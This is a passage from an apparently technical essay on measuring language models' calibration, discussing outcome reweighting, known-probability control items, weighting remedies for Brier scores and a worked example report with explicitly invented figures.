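- Have both models judge the same set of candidate answers.

The model that initially looked better calibrated kept its lead under all three methods in only 28.3% of 120 cases. Reversals occurred in comparisons between large and small models and between the same model with and without reasoning.

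Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default. To bring a model from 80% accuracy down to a weaker model's 60%, the evaluator gives each right answer a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. If the stronger model is 90% confident throughout, this raises its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.30. If the weaker model is 85% confident throughout, its error is 0.25, so the reweighting reverses their ranking.

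Reweighting a model's answers to a different accuracy can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. A model that is right 80% of the time and always says 80% is perfectly calibrated, but after reweighting to 60% accuracy it has an error of 0.20. It could remove that error by falsely claiming 60% confidence. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that a proper score stops being proper when the evaluator weights it by the outcome. Comparing models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong also selects by outcome.

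The uncorrected figures can also be useful, because someone who wants to know how far to trust a stated 90% should prefer the model that is right 80% of the time to the one that is right 60% of the time. The adjusted figures instead estimate how the models would compare if they succeeded equally often. An evaluator can publish both, with each model's accuracy beside them, but shouldn't present the adjusted figure as the true calibration error.

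Known-probability items avoid the problem if the model has to give the probability of an event instead of its confidence in its own answer. The correct probability is then the same for every model, whatever its accuracy. But comparing models on these controls cannot replace a calibration score on the substantive items.

### Three remedies

An evaluator can leave controls out of the headline score, count only the avoidable loss on them, or give them a fixed weight. The table shows the effect of each remedy on the earlier reversal, in which coins made up 40% of the first model's items and 5% of the second's.

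| Method | Model at 0.15 | Model at 0.18 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all items | 0.190 | 0.184 | −0.006 |
| Count only avoidable loss on controls | 0.090 | 0.171 | 0.081 |
| Give controls a weight of 20% | 0.170 | 0.194 | 0.024 |
| Leave controls out | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.030 |

Counting only avoidable loss works well when every item has a known probability, as in the simulated worlds of Dai and colleagues. But an evaluator can't remove the irreducible loss from a real question, so an average over both kinds of item removes it only from the controls. In the table, this average ranks the models correctly but nearly triples the gap between them, because perfect controls now score 0 and the first model has more of them. It can also reverse a ranking. With perfect controls, a model that scores 0.20 on real questions and has 40% controls would score 0.12 overall, ahead of a model that scores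 0.15 on real questions and has 5% controls, which would score 0.1425.

Fixed weights prevent reversals caused by different shares of controls, but the controls still dilute the gap. Fixed weights suit evaluations with several kinds of substantive question. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe a tournament in which some questions stayed open for days and others for months, with a new forecast each day. The organizers averaged each question's daily scores before averaging across questions, so the questions that stayed open longer did not dominate the overall score. Merkle and Hartman extend the three-part split of the Brier score to weighted averages like this one.

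The choice of weights still affects the result. ForecastBench gives equal total weight to questions from prediction markets and questions built from datasets. Dominus notes that 57 market questions therefore influence the superforecasters' score as much as 521 dataset questions, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question. If an evaluator gave 50 coins the same total weight as 200 substantive items, the gap between the two models at the start of this section would fall from 0.05 to 0.025.

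Hamill and Juras recommend calculating skill separately for each group, using its own base rate, and then averaging the results. This removes the false skill in the two-island example but not the dilution, because even a perfect answer to a coin toss has a skill of 0. A model with a skill of 0.40 on 200 substantive items would still drop to 0.32 if 50 coin tosses were added.

For most evaluations, the best choice is to leave controls out of the headline score and report them separately. This removes the distortions they cause without losing any information. If the evaluation is also meant to test probability arithmetic, the controls are substantive items and should have their own score. Epoch AI presents ForecastBench results in a similar way, showing an overall score by default and separate scores for the two types of question.

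Leaving out the controls does not make scores from different substantive questions comparable. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) required every model to answer the same questions and filled in missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast or 0.5, depending on question type. When later models faced different questions, Bastani and colleagues began adjusting scores for the questions' estimated difficulty.

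### A worked report

Suppose the two models from the start of this section answer 200 substantive items and 60 controls with varied probabilities. Each control is a different problem, asked once in a fresh context. Before the first run, the evaluator sets a rule that allows up to three control answers to differ from the known probability by more than 0.03. A set-up that makes such errors on 2% of controls would pass 97% of the time. The figures below are invented, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

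| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score without controls | 0.150 (0.122 to 0.178) | 0.200 (0.165 to 0.235) |
| Skill over always answering 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Calibration error without controls | 0.06 (noise floor 0.05) | 0.11 (noise floor 0.04) |
| Number of controls | 60 | 60 |
| Mean error, all controls | +0.002 (−0.003 to +0.007) | 0.000 (−0.011 to +0.011) |
| Mean error, 20 controls from 0.10 to 0.25 | +0.001 (−0.004 to +0.006) | −0.050 (−0.057 to −0.043) |
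| Mean error, 20 controls from 0.35 to 0.65 | +0.006 (−0.007 to +0.019) | 0.000 (−0.007 to +0.007) |
| Mean error, 20 controls from 0.75 to 0.90 | −0.001 (−0.006 to +0.004) | +0.050 (+0.043 to +0.057) |
| Mean absolute error | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| Errors above 0.03 (3 allowed) | 1: pass | 36: fail |

Below the table, the evaluator should give the paired difference between the two models' Brier scores, which here is 0.050 with an interval from 0.022 to 0.078. The models' separate intervals overlap, so without the paired difference a reader might wrongly conclude that the models could be equally good.

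If the evaluator repeats or rewords any controls, the intervals should account for this. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. Kaplan handles this by resampling each question together with all its rewordings.

A test with only five controls would often produce an interval that contains zero, so such an interval is not enough to show that a model has no bias on the controls. Kaplan instead tests for equivalence, which requires the whole interval to lie within limits chosen in advance. If the limits are −0.03 and +0.03, all of model A's intervals qualify.

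Model B's overall mean error also qualifies, although the model fails the test. It understates low probabilities and overstates high ones by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the average. A report should therefore give the mean error separately for low, medium and high probabilities, since those three rows show the overconfidence. If the replies show no fault in the prompt or parser, model B's score of 0.200 stands.
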